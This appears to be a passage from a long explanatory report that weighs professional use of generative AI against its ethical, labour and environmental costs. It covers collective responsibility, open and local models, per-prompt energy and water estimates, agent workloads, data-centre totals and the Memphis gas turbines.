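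Wheeler thinks individual researchers can deal with some questions about AI tools, such as whether an analysis is transparent and coherent, but structural issues such as energy use, exploitative labour and unequal access need a collective response. She argues that relying on individual researchers to resist exploitative systems is "insufficient" because a few corporations control the infrastructure and their commercial interests influence which kinds of research are easy to do.

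She supports this with a theory of responsibility from the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who applied it to sweatshops. Young argues that people share responsibility for an unjust system when they contribute to it, even by doing things that everyone around them considers normal. This responsibility is about improving the future rather than assigning blame for the past, and people can meet it only by acting together.

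On this account, people who use a chatbot share responsibility for the harm behind it, much as refusers say, but the two sides disagree about what users should do next. Under Young's theory, a conditional user would need to help change the system, for instance by pressing the university's purchasing office or campaigning for regulation. A lecturer who uses AI every day and says that governance is the answer, but does nothing to bring it about, has not met this responsibility.

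The argument is also compatible with refusing AI. Wheeler calls individual resistance insufficient but not pointless, and writes that the objections of researchers, journalists and campaigners matter because moral criticism influences what companies sell. *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?* calls ethical concerns a valid reason for rejecting AI, and also asks for regulation and for ethical alternatives to the big AI companies. People can both refuse AI and campaign for regulation, as Food & Water Watch does.

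The requirements for good governance are clearer for the environment than for labour. Green Screen Coalition's *Within Bounds* (2025) demands that AI systems stay within "planetary boundaries", the limits beyond which human activity risks destabilising the natural systems people depend on. More than 90 civil-society organisations signed this joint statement for an international summit on AI. Wheeler suggests that researchers ask the makers of MAXQDA and NVivo to work with model suppliers that follow fair data practices, and gives the example of Fairly Trained, an initiative that certifies companies that get permission for their training material. Certification would help writers and artists, but a certified company could still underpay its annotators.

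Governance is slow, and people who use AI in the meantime add to the demand for computing. A refuser can reasonably ask why they shouldn't abstain until the rules exist. Conditional users might answer that suppliers listen to their customers. Wheeler's proposals rely on this, since the makers of MAXQDA and NVivo have more reason to please researchers who want AI features than those who would never use them.

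### Conditions that professional bodies propose

Conditional use means little unless the conditions could lead someone to decide against using AI for a particular task. Albornoz and Norori ask scientists to judge an AI tool on its scientific value, its social equity and its environmental costs, from the manufacture of the hardware to its disposal. They note that university researchers often overlook these costs because computing seems free to them.

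Their main practical recommendation is to prefer smaller models built for a specific task, and to process data locally where possible. Such models can be cheaper and work in places with little computing power. One of their case studies is InkubaLM, a small language model for African languages. They also recommend "energy sufficiency", which means designing a project to use less energy. Some funders are moving in the same direction. The Wellcome Trust, a large British funder of health research, is building environmental considerations into its requirements, and scientists who ignore a funder's requirements may lose their grants.

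Albornoz and Norori warn about rebound effects, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more. If a team halves the energy it needs to analyse an interview and then analyses three times as many interviews, its total energy use rises by half. Berdou (2026), writing for the agricultural research network CGIAR, favours small, targeted uses of AI over both a total ban and unrestricted automation. But she thinks efficiency gains may either deepen research or merely increase output, depending on incentives and what clients demand. A rule about model size can't prevent a rebound, so a research group would need to limit its total use.

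The council's paper has little about data workers because it considers social effects only where they relate to environmental costs. The workers it describes are those in computer hardware supply chains, who face toxic chemicals and unsafe conditions.

The Institute of Sustainability and Environmental Professionals (ISEP), the professional body for environmental professionals in Britain, favours using AI, although they might seem the most likely to refuse it. Its deputy chief executive, Baxter (2026), writes in *AI holds risks and opportunities for sustainability professionals* that members need to "actively engage with" the challenge of using AI to best effect while curbing its negative impacts. This is a goal, not a condition for using AI, and almost any user could claim to meet it.

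*Shaping Ethical AI Use*, a guide published in October 2026 by Julie's Bicycle, a British charity for climate action in the arts, is more concrete. It includes an "AI Rider", a list of terms to attach to a contract, which artists and small organisations can adapt and use in negotiations with venues and funders. It also has a set of ethical questions, a framework for setting up advisory groups, and a decision tree. The guide covers "complete divestment" from AI as one option, so it treats refusal as a possible result of weighing the costs.

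The rider could make a practical difference to freelancers. An illustrator who avoids AI in her own work has no say over whether a theatre runs her drawings through an image generator to make its posters, unless the theatre signs a rider that forbids it. But a freelancer who needs the work may not be able to insist on one.

Disclosure is the easiest condition to meet. Wheeler states at the end of her article that she used ChatGPT to condense the text before peer review, and later to explore how to address reviewers' comments. She also got approval from her university's ethics committee to use generative AI on the survey data. Disclosure lets colleagues see how much AI a field uses and question uses that seem pointless, though it doesn't save electricity or raise wages. It only works if people disclose fully, which many journal authors in the Oxford University Press survey did not.

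### Local and open models

The open models that Ibrahim and colleagues recommend would let a researcher use generative AI without paying a large AI company. When the model runs on the researcher's own machine, prompts cost only electricity, and confidential interviews stay on that machine. De Paoli worked this way on a study that used a local copy of the Llama model to analyse sensitive data in line with data protection rules.

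Someone who objects mainly to funding the industry's expansion, as the programmer Balaam does, would gain a good deal from running a downloadable model on their own computer. But several popular downloadable models come from the same large companies: Llama from Meta, Gemma from Google and Phi from Microsoft. The educators' open letter lists Llama among the models its signatories won't promote, and running it on a laptop doesn't change how Meta built it. The Olmo and Pleias models avoid more of the objections because their developers disclose the training data and process, which would meet much of Guest and her co-authors' demand for transparency.

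Local models also take skill to set up. According to *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?*, Friese found that general-purpose models suit qualitative research poorly without further technical work, which qualitative specialists often don't know how to do. Wheeler, who trains other researchers in MAXQDA, needed her university's IT staff or special permissions even to install its updates. Albornoz and Norori expect smaller, local models to make AI more accessible. These models may require less money and computing power, but a schoolteacher with no technical support would still find a chatbot far easier to use.

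Whether a local model saves electricity depends on its size and how people run it. A small model does fewer calculations per word than a large one, so replacing a large commercial model with a small local one can reduce energy use if the small one can do the task. For models of the same size, a data centre may well be more efficient, because it handles many users' requests together on specialised chips, while a desktop computer usually handles one at a time. A researcher who runs a large model on an old workstation, or who has to repeat a task because a small model keeps making errors, could use more energy per task than a colleague using a chatbot. Running a model locally avoids using water to cool a data centre, though power stations may still use water to generate the electricity.

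These comparisons also leave out hardware and training. A laboratory that buys new graphics processors to avoid commercial AI adds to the mining and manufacturing that Albornoz and Norori describe, including the dangers to workers in those supply chains. Even a downloadable model that runs at home was usually trained in a data centre.

Local models also rely on annotated data. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two steps that help turn a program that predicts text into a useful chatbot. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of prompts with suitable answers. In reinforcement learning, they reward behaviour they prefer and penalise behaviour they don't. People often write the examples and judge the answers. Some developers use another model for this work, but that model was probably trained on human annotations too.

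An open developer could make labour conditions easier to check by publishing who annotated its data, where and for what pay, since the data alone doesn't reveal this. Pleias is experimenting with consent and community control over the texts it trains on, which addresses the complaint about using people's writing without permission. But a professional who refuses AI because of how companies treat data workers would still need to know the terms under which people labelled the data.

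## How much electricity and carbon one professional's use adds

The proportionality argument and the conditional users' reply to it both depend on how much electricity a task uses. A short chatbot question uses a tiny amount, but an agent working through a large dataset can use several hundred times as much, even if the user types no more. Published estimates for what seems to be the same task can also differ by a factor of ten, usually because researchers counted different things or tested the model under different conditions.

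### How researchers estimate the energy of an answer

AI models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model reads the tokens of a prompt together, then produces its answer one token at a time. Producing the answer usually takes most of the electricity, so the length of the answer tends to affect electricity use more than the length of the prompt. Researchers report this use in watt-hours (Wh). A 10-watt light bulb uses one watt-hour in six minutes, and a thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the usual unit on household bills.

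Few outsiders can measure a commercial model directly, so many of them calculate instead. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, start from a machine with eight AI chips. Apart from a term for future savings, their formula is:

E = PUE × P × L ÷ (3.6 × T)

E is the energy per answer in watt-hours, P is the machine's power in kilowatts, L is the number of tokens in the answer, and T is the number of tokens the machine produces per second across all users. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use, so it accounts for cooling and other overheads. The 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours.

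If the machine draws 7.1 kilowatts and produces 2,300 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes up 0.13 seconds of its time, or about 0.26 Wh. With a PUE of 1.2, the total is 0.31 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues ran the formula on 10,000 random combinations of power, overhead and answer length for three open models about the size of leading commercial ones. Their median was also 0.31 Wh, and half of their results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

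The electricity used per query depends heavily on how many people share the machine. Commercial services process many requests together (batching), while some benchmarks send one at a time and leave the chips mostly idle. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), one such benchmark gives about 1 Wh per query. For the same model, Oviedo and colleagues estimate 0.09 Wh under commercial conditions and cite a separate measurement of 0.05 Wh.

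### What the estimates for chat include

An estimate also depends on what it counts, known as its system boundary. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the electricity Google's own machines used to answer Gemini prompts in May 2025. The median text prompt used 0.10 Wh when they counted only the active AI chips, and 0.24 Wh when they added the ordinary processors and memory, the spare machines kept ready for surges in traffic, and the cooling. They left out training, the internet connection and the user's own device.

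Google's carbon figure for the same prompt is 0.03 grams, after crediting the company for clean electricity it has bought under contract. At the American grid average of 341 grams of CO2 per kWh, 0.24 Wh would produce 0.08 grams. The gap between the two methods can be far larger. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how companies should account for their AI emissions, cites Meta's figures for training its Llama 3.3 model, which were 11,390 tonnes by the grid average and zero after crediting clean-power purchases.

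Google's 0.24 Wh is a median, so half of all text prompts used more. The average could be well above it, because a few very long answers use a large share of the electricity. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion ordinary queries would use an average of 0.73 Wh each, more than twice their own median. Part of the difference is an allowance for spare machines and networking, and the rest comes from the long answers.

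The companies have an interest in reporting low figures. Oviedo and all his co-authors work for Microsoft. Vahdat and Dean (2025), in *How much energy does Google’s AI use?*, state that no third party has verified Google's data. Sam Altman of OpenAI gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query without explaining how he got it. But outsiders have reached similar results. Two sets of measurements on the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, gave 0.21 Wh per query after adjustments, compared with the 0.39 Wh that Oviedo and colleagues estimate. Most such measurements cover only the chips, so the real gap is probably smaller.

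Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a higher figure because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a 100-word message to a free chatbot at around 0.6 Wh. A microwave uses more than that in ten seconds. The average American household would have to send over 400 such messages a day to add 1% to its daily energy use.

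An estimate anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7 Wh is defensible for a short text exchange, depending on what it includes and whether it is a median or an average. Images and video generally take more, and Oviedo and colleagues left them out of their model.

### Why researchers dropped the figure of 3 Wh

People who object to AI on environmental grounds may still come across a much higher figure, 2.9 or 3 Wh per ChatGPT prompt. It comes from a 2023 article in *Joule* by Alex de Vries, who did not measure any prompts. Global Footprint Network's *Digging Deeper* (2026) reproduces a chatbot's account of the calculation, in which he divided an outside estimate of the daily electricity use of ChatGPT's servers, 564 megawatt-hours, by 195 million daily requests. A chatbot is not a reliable source for how the figure was calculated, but the division does give 2.9 Wh.

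Elsworth and colleagues say the estimate depends on guesses about the hardware, the size of the model and the length of a typical exchange. It was also based on an older generation of chips. Oviedo and colleagues call it outdated because it ignores batching and the software that lets one machine serve many people efficiently. They say the same of two estimates that the International Energy Agency (IEA) published in 2025, and conclude that such estimates are 4 to 20 times too high for commercial services.

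That conclusion applies to recent services, and less clearly to earlier ones. Google reports that the energy of its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. If so, the same kind of prompt took about 8 Wh in May 2024, well above de Vries's figure of 3 Wh. He may have been wrong about ChatGPT in 2023, but his figure was not absurd for a chatbot at the time. The drop is also a reason to distrust any per-prompt figure more than a year or so old, including the low ones.

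### Reasoning and agents

Many current models write out long reasoning, which the user may never see, before they answer. Oviedo and colleagues modelled this with answers of about 5,000 tokens instead of 300. The median energy use rose from 0.31 Wh to 3.91 Wh, nearly in proportion to the extra tokens, and half the results fell between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1, one of the three models, was 10.6 Wh.

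Agents multiply this again because they call the model repeatedly. Bistline and colleagues put the number of calls per request at 5 to more than 50. Boettiger, who tracks the energy use of his own AI workloads, cites a 2025 study in which two ways of running agents multiplied the energy per task by between 62 and 137.

Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, gives an unusually detailed account of his own use in the Skeptical Science post *The real energy use of agentic AI*. It covers eight weeks of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from 31 May to 25 July 2026. Claude Code saves the token count of every model call on the user's computer, so he did not have to estimate the total. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 model calls, about 12 per prompt, which processed 3.2 billion tokens.

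His best estimate is that this took 170 kWh of data centre electricity, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. That is around 150 Wh per prompt, about 600 times as much as the median chat prompt uses. Multiplying his 1,138 prompts by the published figure for chat would have given 0.3 kWh for the whole eight weeks.

Of those tokens, 96% were text that the model had already read. Whenever an agent opens a file or runs a command, the model rereads the whole session so far, including the instructions, the files and its own earlier steps. In each of Hausfather's calls, the model reread an average of roughly 220,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel. The text and code that the model wrote made up 0.4% of his tokens.

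Re-reading text takes less electricity than reading it for the first time, because the system retrieves the results of its earlier calculations from a cache. Nobody outside the companies knows how much less. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, and Hausfather assumed that they also use a tenth of the normal energy, with a range of 1% to 25%.

That assumption accounts for most of the spread in his estimate. His main method uses Bistline and colleagues' rates of 0.32 Wh per thousand tokens of new input and 0.96 Wh per thousand tokens of output. At those rates, and before overheads, the output took about 12 kWh and the new input a little under 40 kWh. The re-reading took about 10 kWh if cached tokens use 1% of the energy of new ones, 100 kWh at 10%, and nearly 250 kWh at 25%.

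The rates are also uncertain. Anthropic publishes no energy figures, so Bistline and colleagues derived the rates from Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, assuming a prompt of about 500 tokens. The estimate for long Claude sessions therefore depends on a measurement of short Gemini chats. Bistline and colleagues warn that fixed rates per token tend to underestimate the energy used by long sessions and agents. Hausfather tried two other published methods and got results within the same range, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both also assume that a cached token uses about a tenth of the energy. His range of a factor of two either way probably understates the uncertainty, but even his lowest figure is 250 times the chat rate.

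Hausfather is also, by his own account, a heavier user than most. His median session used around 600 Wh and involved more than a hundred model calls, while another analyst, Simon Couch, found a median of 41 Wh and 24 calls. On his heaviest day, when several agents worked in parallel on a large geographical analysis, Hausfather used about 11 kWh, more than a third of what an average American home uses in a day. A biologist who asks an agent to tidy up a script once a week will use far less.

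### A year of professional use

A lecturer who sends a chatbot twenty short prompts on each of 230 working days would send 4,600 a year. At 0.3 Wh per prompt, that would use 1.4 kWh of electricity, which an average American household uses in a little over an hour. At 341 grams of CO2 per kWh, it would emit about half a kilogram.

Hausfather also typed about twenty prompts a day, although he worked weekends too. A full year at his rate would use 1,100 kWh and emit about 370 kg, with a range of 150 to 730 kg.

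| Pattern of use | Electricity per prompt | Electricity per year | CO2 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,600 short chat prompts | 0.3 Wh | 1.4 kWh | 0.5 kg |
| The same, at Ostrovsky's figure, which includes development | 0.6 Wh | 2.8 kWh | 0.9 kg |
| 4,600 long reasoning answers, at the median of Oviedo and colleagues | 3.91 Wh | 18 kWh | 6 kg |
| Hausfather's use of agents, continued for a year | about 150 Wh | 1,100 kWh | 370 kg |

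Hausfather compares the 370 kg from his year of AI use to about half the emissions of a return economy flight from San Francisco to New York. It is roughly 8% of the yearly emissions of a typical American petrol car, and 2% of an average American's total emissions. The flight figure covers only the CO2 from the fuel. He notes that vapour trails and other effects would add at least half as much again, which would bring his AI use closer to a third of the flight.

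The 370 kg doesn't include training. In a worked example of a small finance company, Bistline and colleagues found that training made up 32% to 56% of the footprint, depending on how many tokens they assumed the model would process in its lifetime. If those shares held for Hausfather, his total would be about 540 to 840 kg, but they may not, because so many of his tokens came from the cache.

Location can change the result just as much in the other direction. Carbon emissions per kWh vary more than fivefold between parts of the American grid, and Hausfather calculates that running his work on largely clean power would cut his footprint by about 90%. A user can't easily act on this, since Anthropic doesn't disclose where its data centres are or where their electricity comes from.

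It is hard to justify the lecturer's refusal by the emissions from the prompts alone. Half a kilogram a year is too little to outweigh even a modest benefit, and that would still be true if the estimate were off by a factor of ten. The heavy user of agents accounts for a few hundred kilograms, about as much as a flight that many academics would now think twice about, so it makes sense to ask whether the work justifies the emissions. Such a user can also cut back more. Hausfather sends simple jobs to smaller models, which he thinks use five to seven times less energy per token, although he bases that estimate on their prices. Whether either user is also responsible for a share of the industry's total emissions is a separate moral question.

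### The total for all data centres

For refusers such as Balaam, the industry's total matters more. The IEA, an intergovernmental energy body, estimates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, in 2025. It expects the total to roughly double to 950 TWh by 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. A newer IEA projection, reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), puts the 2030 total at roughly 1,000 TWh.

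Most of this electricity is not yet used for AI, because data centres also run streaming, banking and the rest of the internet. Hannah Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, uses the IEA's figure of 155 TWh for sites that specialise in AI, just under a third of the data-centre total and about 0.5% of the world's electricity. But consumption at these sites rose by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres and, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, 3% for electricity demand as a whole. The IEA expects consumption at the AI sites to triple by 2030.

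This forecast is fairly firm until 2030, although AI forecasts in general deserve suspicion. Ritchie points out that the IEA's four scenarios for that year all fall within about 100 TWh of the central one. New data centres take years to build, and shortages of chips and grid connections limit how fast companies can add more. The scenarios diverge after 2030.

Demand is also much higher in some places than global percentages suggest. Data centres use about 5% of electricity in the United States, more than 20% in Ireland and over a quarter in Virginia. A university in Dublin may reasonably care more about demand on its local grid than about the global share.

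The IEA expects carbon emissions from data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or around 2% of emissions from electricity worldwide. In *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion*, a newsletter article, Kolasi and Damiani (2026) estimate that AI already causes 1.2% of all greenhouse gas emissions, which they say is more than five times what others have reported. The IEA's electricity figures are a better guide, because the agency calculates them from the number of servers shipped and the power each one draws.

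Some of the new electricity will be dirtier than the grid average. Developers who can't get a grid connection quickly are planning their own gas-fired power stations, mainly in the United States. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas may power data centres by 2030, though only about a fifth of the American projects it tracks by satellite have begun clearing land or building. Bistline and colleagues report that about 30% of planned American data centre capacity includes plans for on-site generation, nearly three quarters of it powered by gas. Technology companies also signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025. But if new gas plants supply the extra demand, a calculation that uses the average of 341 grams may understate its effect.

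### Air pollution near Memphis

Carbon figures leave out the harm that gas turbines do to people who live near them. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI hurriedly installed turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, to power Colossus 1, the data centre where it trained its Grok 4 model. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 analysis for the magazine *TIME* in which University of Tennessee researchers found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived. The timing suggests that the turbines caused the spike but doesn't prove it.

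In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI over 27 gas turbines at a second site, in Southaven, Mississippi, just outside Memphis. The turbines power the Colossus 2 data centre. According to Jones (2026), in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, the NAACP alleges that xAI built and ran them without the required air permits or the best available pollution controls. On 19 October a federal judge rejected the US Justice Department's attempt to have the case dismissed. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that xAI's own attempt also failed. By late October the court had not decided whether xAI broke the law.

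A tonne of CO2 does the same damage to the climate wherever it is emitted, but nitrogen dioxide mostly harms the people nearby. Dividing the Memphis pollution among millions of users would give a tiny figure per prompt, but residents would still breathe the same air. This kind of harm is a better reason to object to a particular supplier than to AI in general, because many data centres are far from homes or take their power from the grid, and using Gemini does not add to the pollution from Grok's turbines.

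### How small uses and a large total are both true

The number of text queries explains only a small part of AI's total electricity use. ChatGPT was receiving 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025, and at a fraction of a watt-hour each, that many can add up to the output of a power station. Ritchie supposes that the world sends chatbots 10 billion text queries a day and that each takes 1 Wh, which is a generous estimate. Those queries would use 3.65 TWh a year, or about 2% of what the AI sites used in 2025.

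Nobody outside the AI companies knows exactly where the other 98% goes, because the companies don't publish a breakdown. Training takes some of it. Training Grok 4 reportedly used 0.31 TWh, and Ostrovsky notes that companies use many times more computing on experiments and abandoned models than on final training runs. Video generation probably takes a lot too. Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation is AI that people hardly notice, such as summaries above search results, social media feeds, advertising, translation, and features inside office software.

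If all eight billion people sent as many chat prompts as the lecturer in the worked example, they would use about 11 TWh a year, or 7% of what the AI sites used in 2025. About 140 million people using agents as intensively as Hausfather does would use as much as those sites did. Far fewer people use agents that intensively today, but the number wouldn't have to grow very far for agents to make up a large part of the total.

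Both sides can therefore mislead with accurate numbers. The 485 TWh figure includes online banking and many other services, so it can't all be blamed on people chatting to ChatGPT. Google's 0.24 Wh figure describes only the lightest kind of use, so it doesn't answer every environmental objection, especially as more programmers and scientists move to the heaviest kind. A professional who gives up chatbots may also still be using AI each time they search the web.

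### Why efficiency has not reduced the total

The IEA says the energy used per AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year. Even so, the AI sites used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. If all their tasks had become ten times as efficient, the sites would have had to do about fifteen times as much work to use that much more electricity.

Part of this growth is the rebound effect that Albornoz and Norori warned research groups about. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when the extra use outweighs the saving. Hausfather estimates that his eight weeks of work would have taken 950 kWh on 2020 hardware instead of 170. But at 2020 prices he might never have set off 14,000 model calls, so it would be wrong to say that better chips saved him 780 kWh.

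Some of the growth has causes other than rebound. Models have become much more capable, and companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars making them available. ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026, and many of those people came because it could do more, not because each answer took less electricity. Ostrovsky adds that companies have put much of the efficiency saving into larger models, which attract more customers. There is good evidence that total use has grown faster than efficiency, but much weaker evidence on how much of that use efficiency caused.

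Oviedo and colleagues are more hopeful, expecting improvements already in use or nearly ready to cut the energy of a query by a further factor of 8 to 20. They also point to a history of exaggerated forecasts. According to one from 1999, the internet could take half of America's electricity by 2010, but data centres peaked at around 2%. Those failed forecasts are no reason to doubt the 50% rise in 2025, which has already happened.

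Their own figures also show how easily a change in habits can cancel efficiency gains. A billion ordinary queries use 0.73 gigawatt-hours. If one query in ten becomes a long reasoning answer, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, and a fairly cautious estimate of efficiency gains brings it back down only to 0.8. If three in ten did, the total before any efficiency gains would be about 3.6 gigawatt-hours. They acknowledge that using less energy per query may not reduce total energy use.

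Hausfather argues against both feeling guilty about using AI and abstaining from it, and he doubts that restraint by heavy users will change the total much. He thinks the source of the electricity matters most, because clean power cuts emissions however much computing people do, and he sees the shift to on-site gas power as a move in the wrong direction.

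## How much water AI uses, and where

Most of the water used to produce an AI answer evaporates at power stations and reservoirs, often far from the data centre. Data centres use water directly on site, mainly for cooling, and indirectly through the generation of their electricity. Coal, gas and nuclear plants evaporate water to get rid of waste heat, and water evaporates from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. Wind and solar power need very little water.

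Figures for either kind can measure withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a river, an aquifer or the mains, while consumption is the part the user doesn't return, usually because it evaporates. A power station that pumps river water through its cooling system and puts it back slightly warmer withdraws a lot of water but consumes little of it. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, a review of 31 studies, cites withdrawal rates above 200 litres per kWh for some kinds of plant and consumption rates below 5 for similar plants. One widely repeated forecast, that AI will account for 4.2 to 6.6 trillion litres in 2027, is for withdrawal, so reading it as consumption overestimates the loss many times over.

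### Cooling with water or with electricity

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which air or liquid carries out of the building. A cooling tower sprays warm water into moving air, and the water that evaporates takes the heat with it. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans blowing outside air across sealed pipes. It evaporates no water but needs more electricity, especially on hot days, when the building may also need refrigeration.

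*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites company disclosures that water-cooled data centres can use 25% to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, particularly in summer. The gap may be smaller over a whole year. In Nevada, one company's mainly dry-cooled site had a power usage effectiveness (total energy use divided by the energy used for computing) 6% to 10% higher than its water-cooled site's.

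Dry cooling uses more electricity, which moves some of the water use to power stations. Guidi and Dominici (2026) estimate in *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* that generating electricity for large American data centres consumes about 2 litres of water per kWh. At that rate, using 10% more electricity would add about 0.2 litres per kWh, compared with the litre or so that evaporative cooling can use on site. Dry cooling would then save water overall but increase carbon emissions.

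Companies often advertise "closed-loop" cooling, in which the liquid that cools the chips circulates in sealed pipes. Masanet warns that these systems may still consume water, because the last stage, which releases the heat outdoors, can rely on evaporation. Filling the pipes takes little water. He estimates 0.5 to 1.5 million litres for the chilled-water loop of a large data centre, which is what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. He also expects the trade-off between water and electricity to ease, because newer AI machines can run on warmer coolant. With coolant at 45°C, a dry cooler alone can release the heat until the outside air reaches about 40°C.

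### The bottle of water

The claim that each prompt uses a bottle of water grew out of work by Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which Ren co-wrote, multiplies the electricity a prompt uses by the litres of water consumed per kWh, both on site and at power stations. It estimates that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, used half a litre for every 10 to 50 prompts, depending on where the data centre was. Pinheiro Privette, in *AI and Water*, divides that half litre into 65 millilitres of direct use and 435 of indirect use.

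In September 2024 the Washington Post, working with Ren, reported that GPT-4 used 519 mL of water to write a 100-word email (reprinted by Reader Supported News as *A Bottle of Water Per Email*). The estimate used much the same method as before, but assumed 140 Wh of electricity per prompt, up from about 4 Wh.

In *I might have found the specific way…*, Masley, an independent researcher and outspoken critic of the bottle claim, tries to work out where the figure of 140 Wh per email came from. He points out that the kind of server that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts, so one email would have occupied a whole server for 50 seconds, even though such servers handle many requests at once. He thinks Ren started with about 5 Wh for an email written by a model with 70 billion parameters, then multiplied by 26 because GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters.

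But GPT-4 was reportedly a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token, in this case about 280 billion. That would justify multiplying by four. The starting figure also came from a laboratory set-up that was probably 4 to 20 times less efficient than a commercial service. After accounting for two smaller errors about the length of the text, Masley concludes that the bottle figure was 50 to 250 times too high.

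Ren gives a different source. He told Sentient, for its article *Everyone’s Talking About ChatGPT’s Water Use*, that the energy figure was a mid-2024 estimate from EcoLogits, an organisation that assesses the footprint of AI services. Ren is more likely to know where his own number came from, so Masley may have the details wrong. But Ren agrees that people should stop using the figure. He calls it "time-specific, assumption-based" and says it should not be used to describe ChatGPT in general or today's optimised systems.

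Ren also defends the figure as the best estimate possible at the time. But Google's data imply that a typical Gemini prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, far less than 140 Wh. The estimate was probably much too high when the Post published it, and it is now also out of date.

Ren's revised estimate, which became public in May 2026, is about 15 mL of water for an average chatbot prompt, or one tablespoon. Roughly 5 mL of that is used on site. Half a litre divided by 33 is almost exactly 15 mL, and 33 is the factor by which Google says it cut the energy use of a typical prompt in a year. If Ren got his figure that way, he scaled down the old estimate rather than making a new one, and any error in the original remains.

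### What a prompt uses now

Google puts the water use of its median Gemini text prompt at 0.26 mL, about five drops. *Expert Assessment* (2025) points out that this covers only on-site cooling. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports researchers' objection that the real figure is far higher once power stations are included. American electricity generation consumes about 2 litres of water per kWh on average, so generating the prompt's 0.24 Wh would consume another 0.47 mL. That brings the total to 0.73 mL, nearly three times Google's figure but less than a quarter of a teaspoon.

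Other estimates are higher. EcoLogits now gives 6.11 mL for an email written by ChatGPT, and the French company Mistral gives 45 mL for a query to its own model. A UN report described in Free Press Journal's *AI Could Use Water Equal To 1.3 Billion People By 2030* gives 29 mL for a text prompt. Ren said in a November 2025 talk, covered by CASW's *Uncovering the tangled story behind AI’s water use*, that all such numbers "can be correct within their own context". Comparing the estimates directly can mislead because they differ in the model used, the length of the answer and which parts of the system they count.

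Ren's figure of 15 mL per prompt can be checked against electricity use. Guidi and Dominici's totals of 300 billion litres and 116 TWh work out at 2.6 litres per kWh, counting both direct and indirect water use. At that rate, 15 mL implies nearly 6 Wh per prompt, which is much too high for a short text exchange but not far above the roughly 4 Wh of a long reasoning answer.

The table applies these estimates to the lecturer's 4,600 prompts a year and adds Hausfather's heavy use of agents.

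| Pattern of use | Water per prompt | Water per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4,600 chat prompts, Google's figure (cooling only) | 0.26 mL | 1.2 litres |
| The same, with power stations added | 0.73 mL | 3.3 litres |
| 4,600 prompts at EcoLogits' figure for an email | 6.11 mL | 28 litres |
| 4,600 prompts at Ren's revised figure | 15 mL | 69 litres |
| 4,600 prompts at half a litre each | 500 mL | 2,300 litres |
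| Hausfather's use of agents, at 2.6 litres per kWh | about 390 mL | 2,900 litres |

The bottle claim is wrong for a chat message. It is fairly close for one of Hausfather's prompts, but only because his agent happened to use about 150 Wh per prompt, near the 140 Wh the Post had assumed for an email. Uncertainty about his electricity use alone means his yearly water use could be anywhere from 1,200 to 5,600 litres.

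Producing a kilogram of beef takes 925 litres of water, excluding rain, according to a figure cited by Sentient, which favours eating less meat. At that rate, Hausfather's year of AI use would take as much water as about three kilograms of beef, and the average American eats around 37 kilograms a year. Even at Ren's revised figure, the lecturer's year of AI use takes as much water as 75 grams of beef, less than the amount in a typical burger.

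### Totals for the industry

de Vries-Gao (2025), in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, estimates that AI systems could consume between 312.5 and 764.6 billion litres in 2025. He is the researcher behind the old figure of 3 Wh per ChatGPT prompt. The low end assumes that AI draws 9.4 gigawatts all year, its estimated level at the end of 2024, and the high end assumes 23 gigawatts, the level it might reach by the end of 2025. Both ends work out at about 3.8 litres per kWh, so the range, wide as it is, leaves out any doubt about how much water each kWh takes.

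Multiplying his rate by the IEA's 155 TWh for AI sites in 2025 gives about 590 billion litres. Guidi and Dominici's lower American rate gives about 400 billion. The IEA estimated that all the world's data centres consumed 560 billion litres in 2023. De Vries-Gao thinks the IEA's figure for indirect use is far too low. His university, VU Amsterdam, says it is too low by a factor of three to four.

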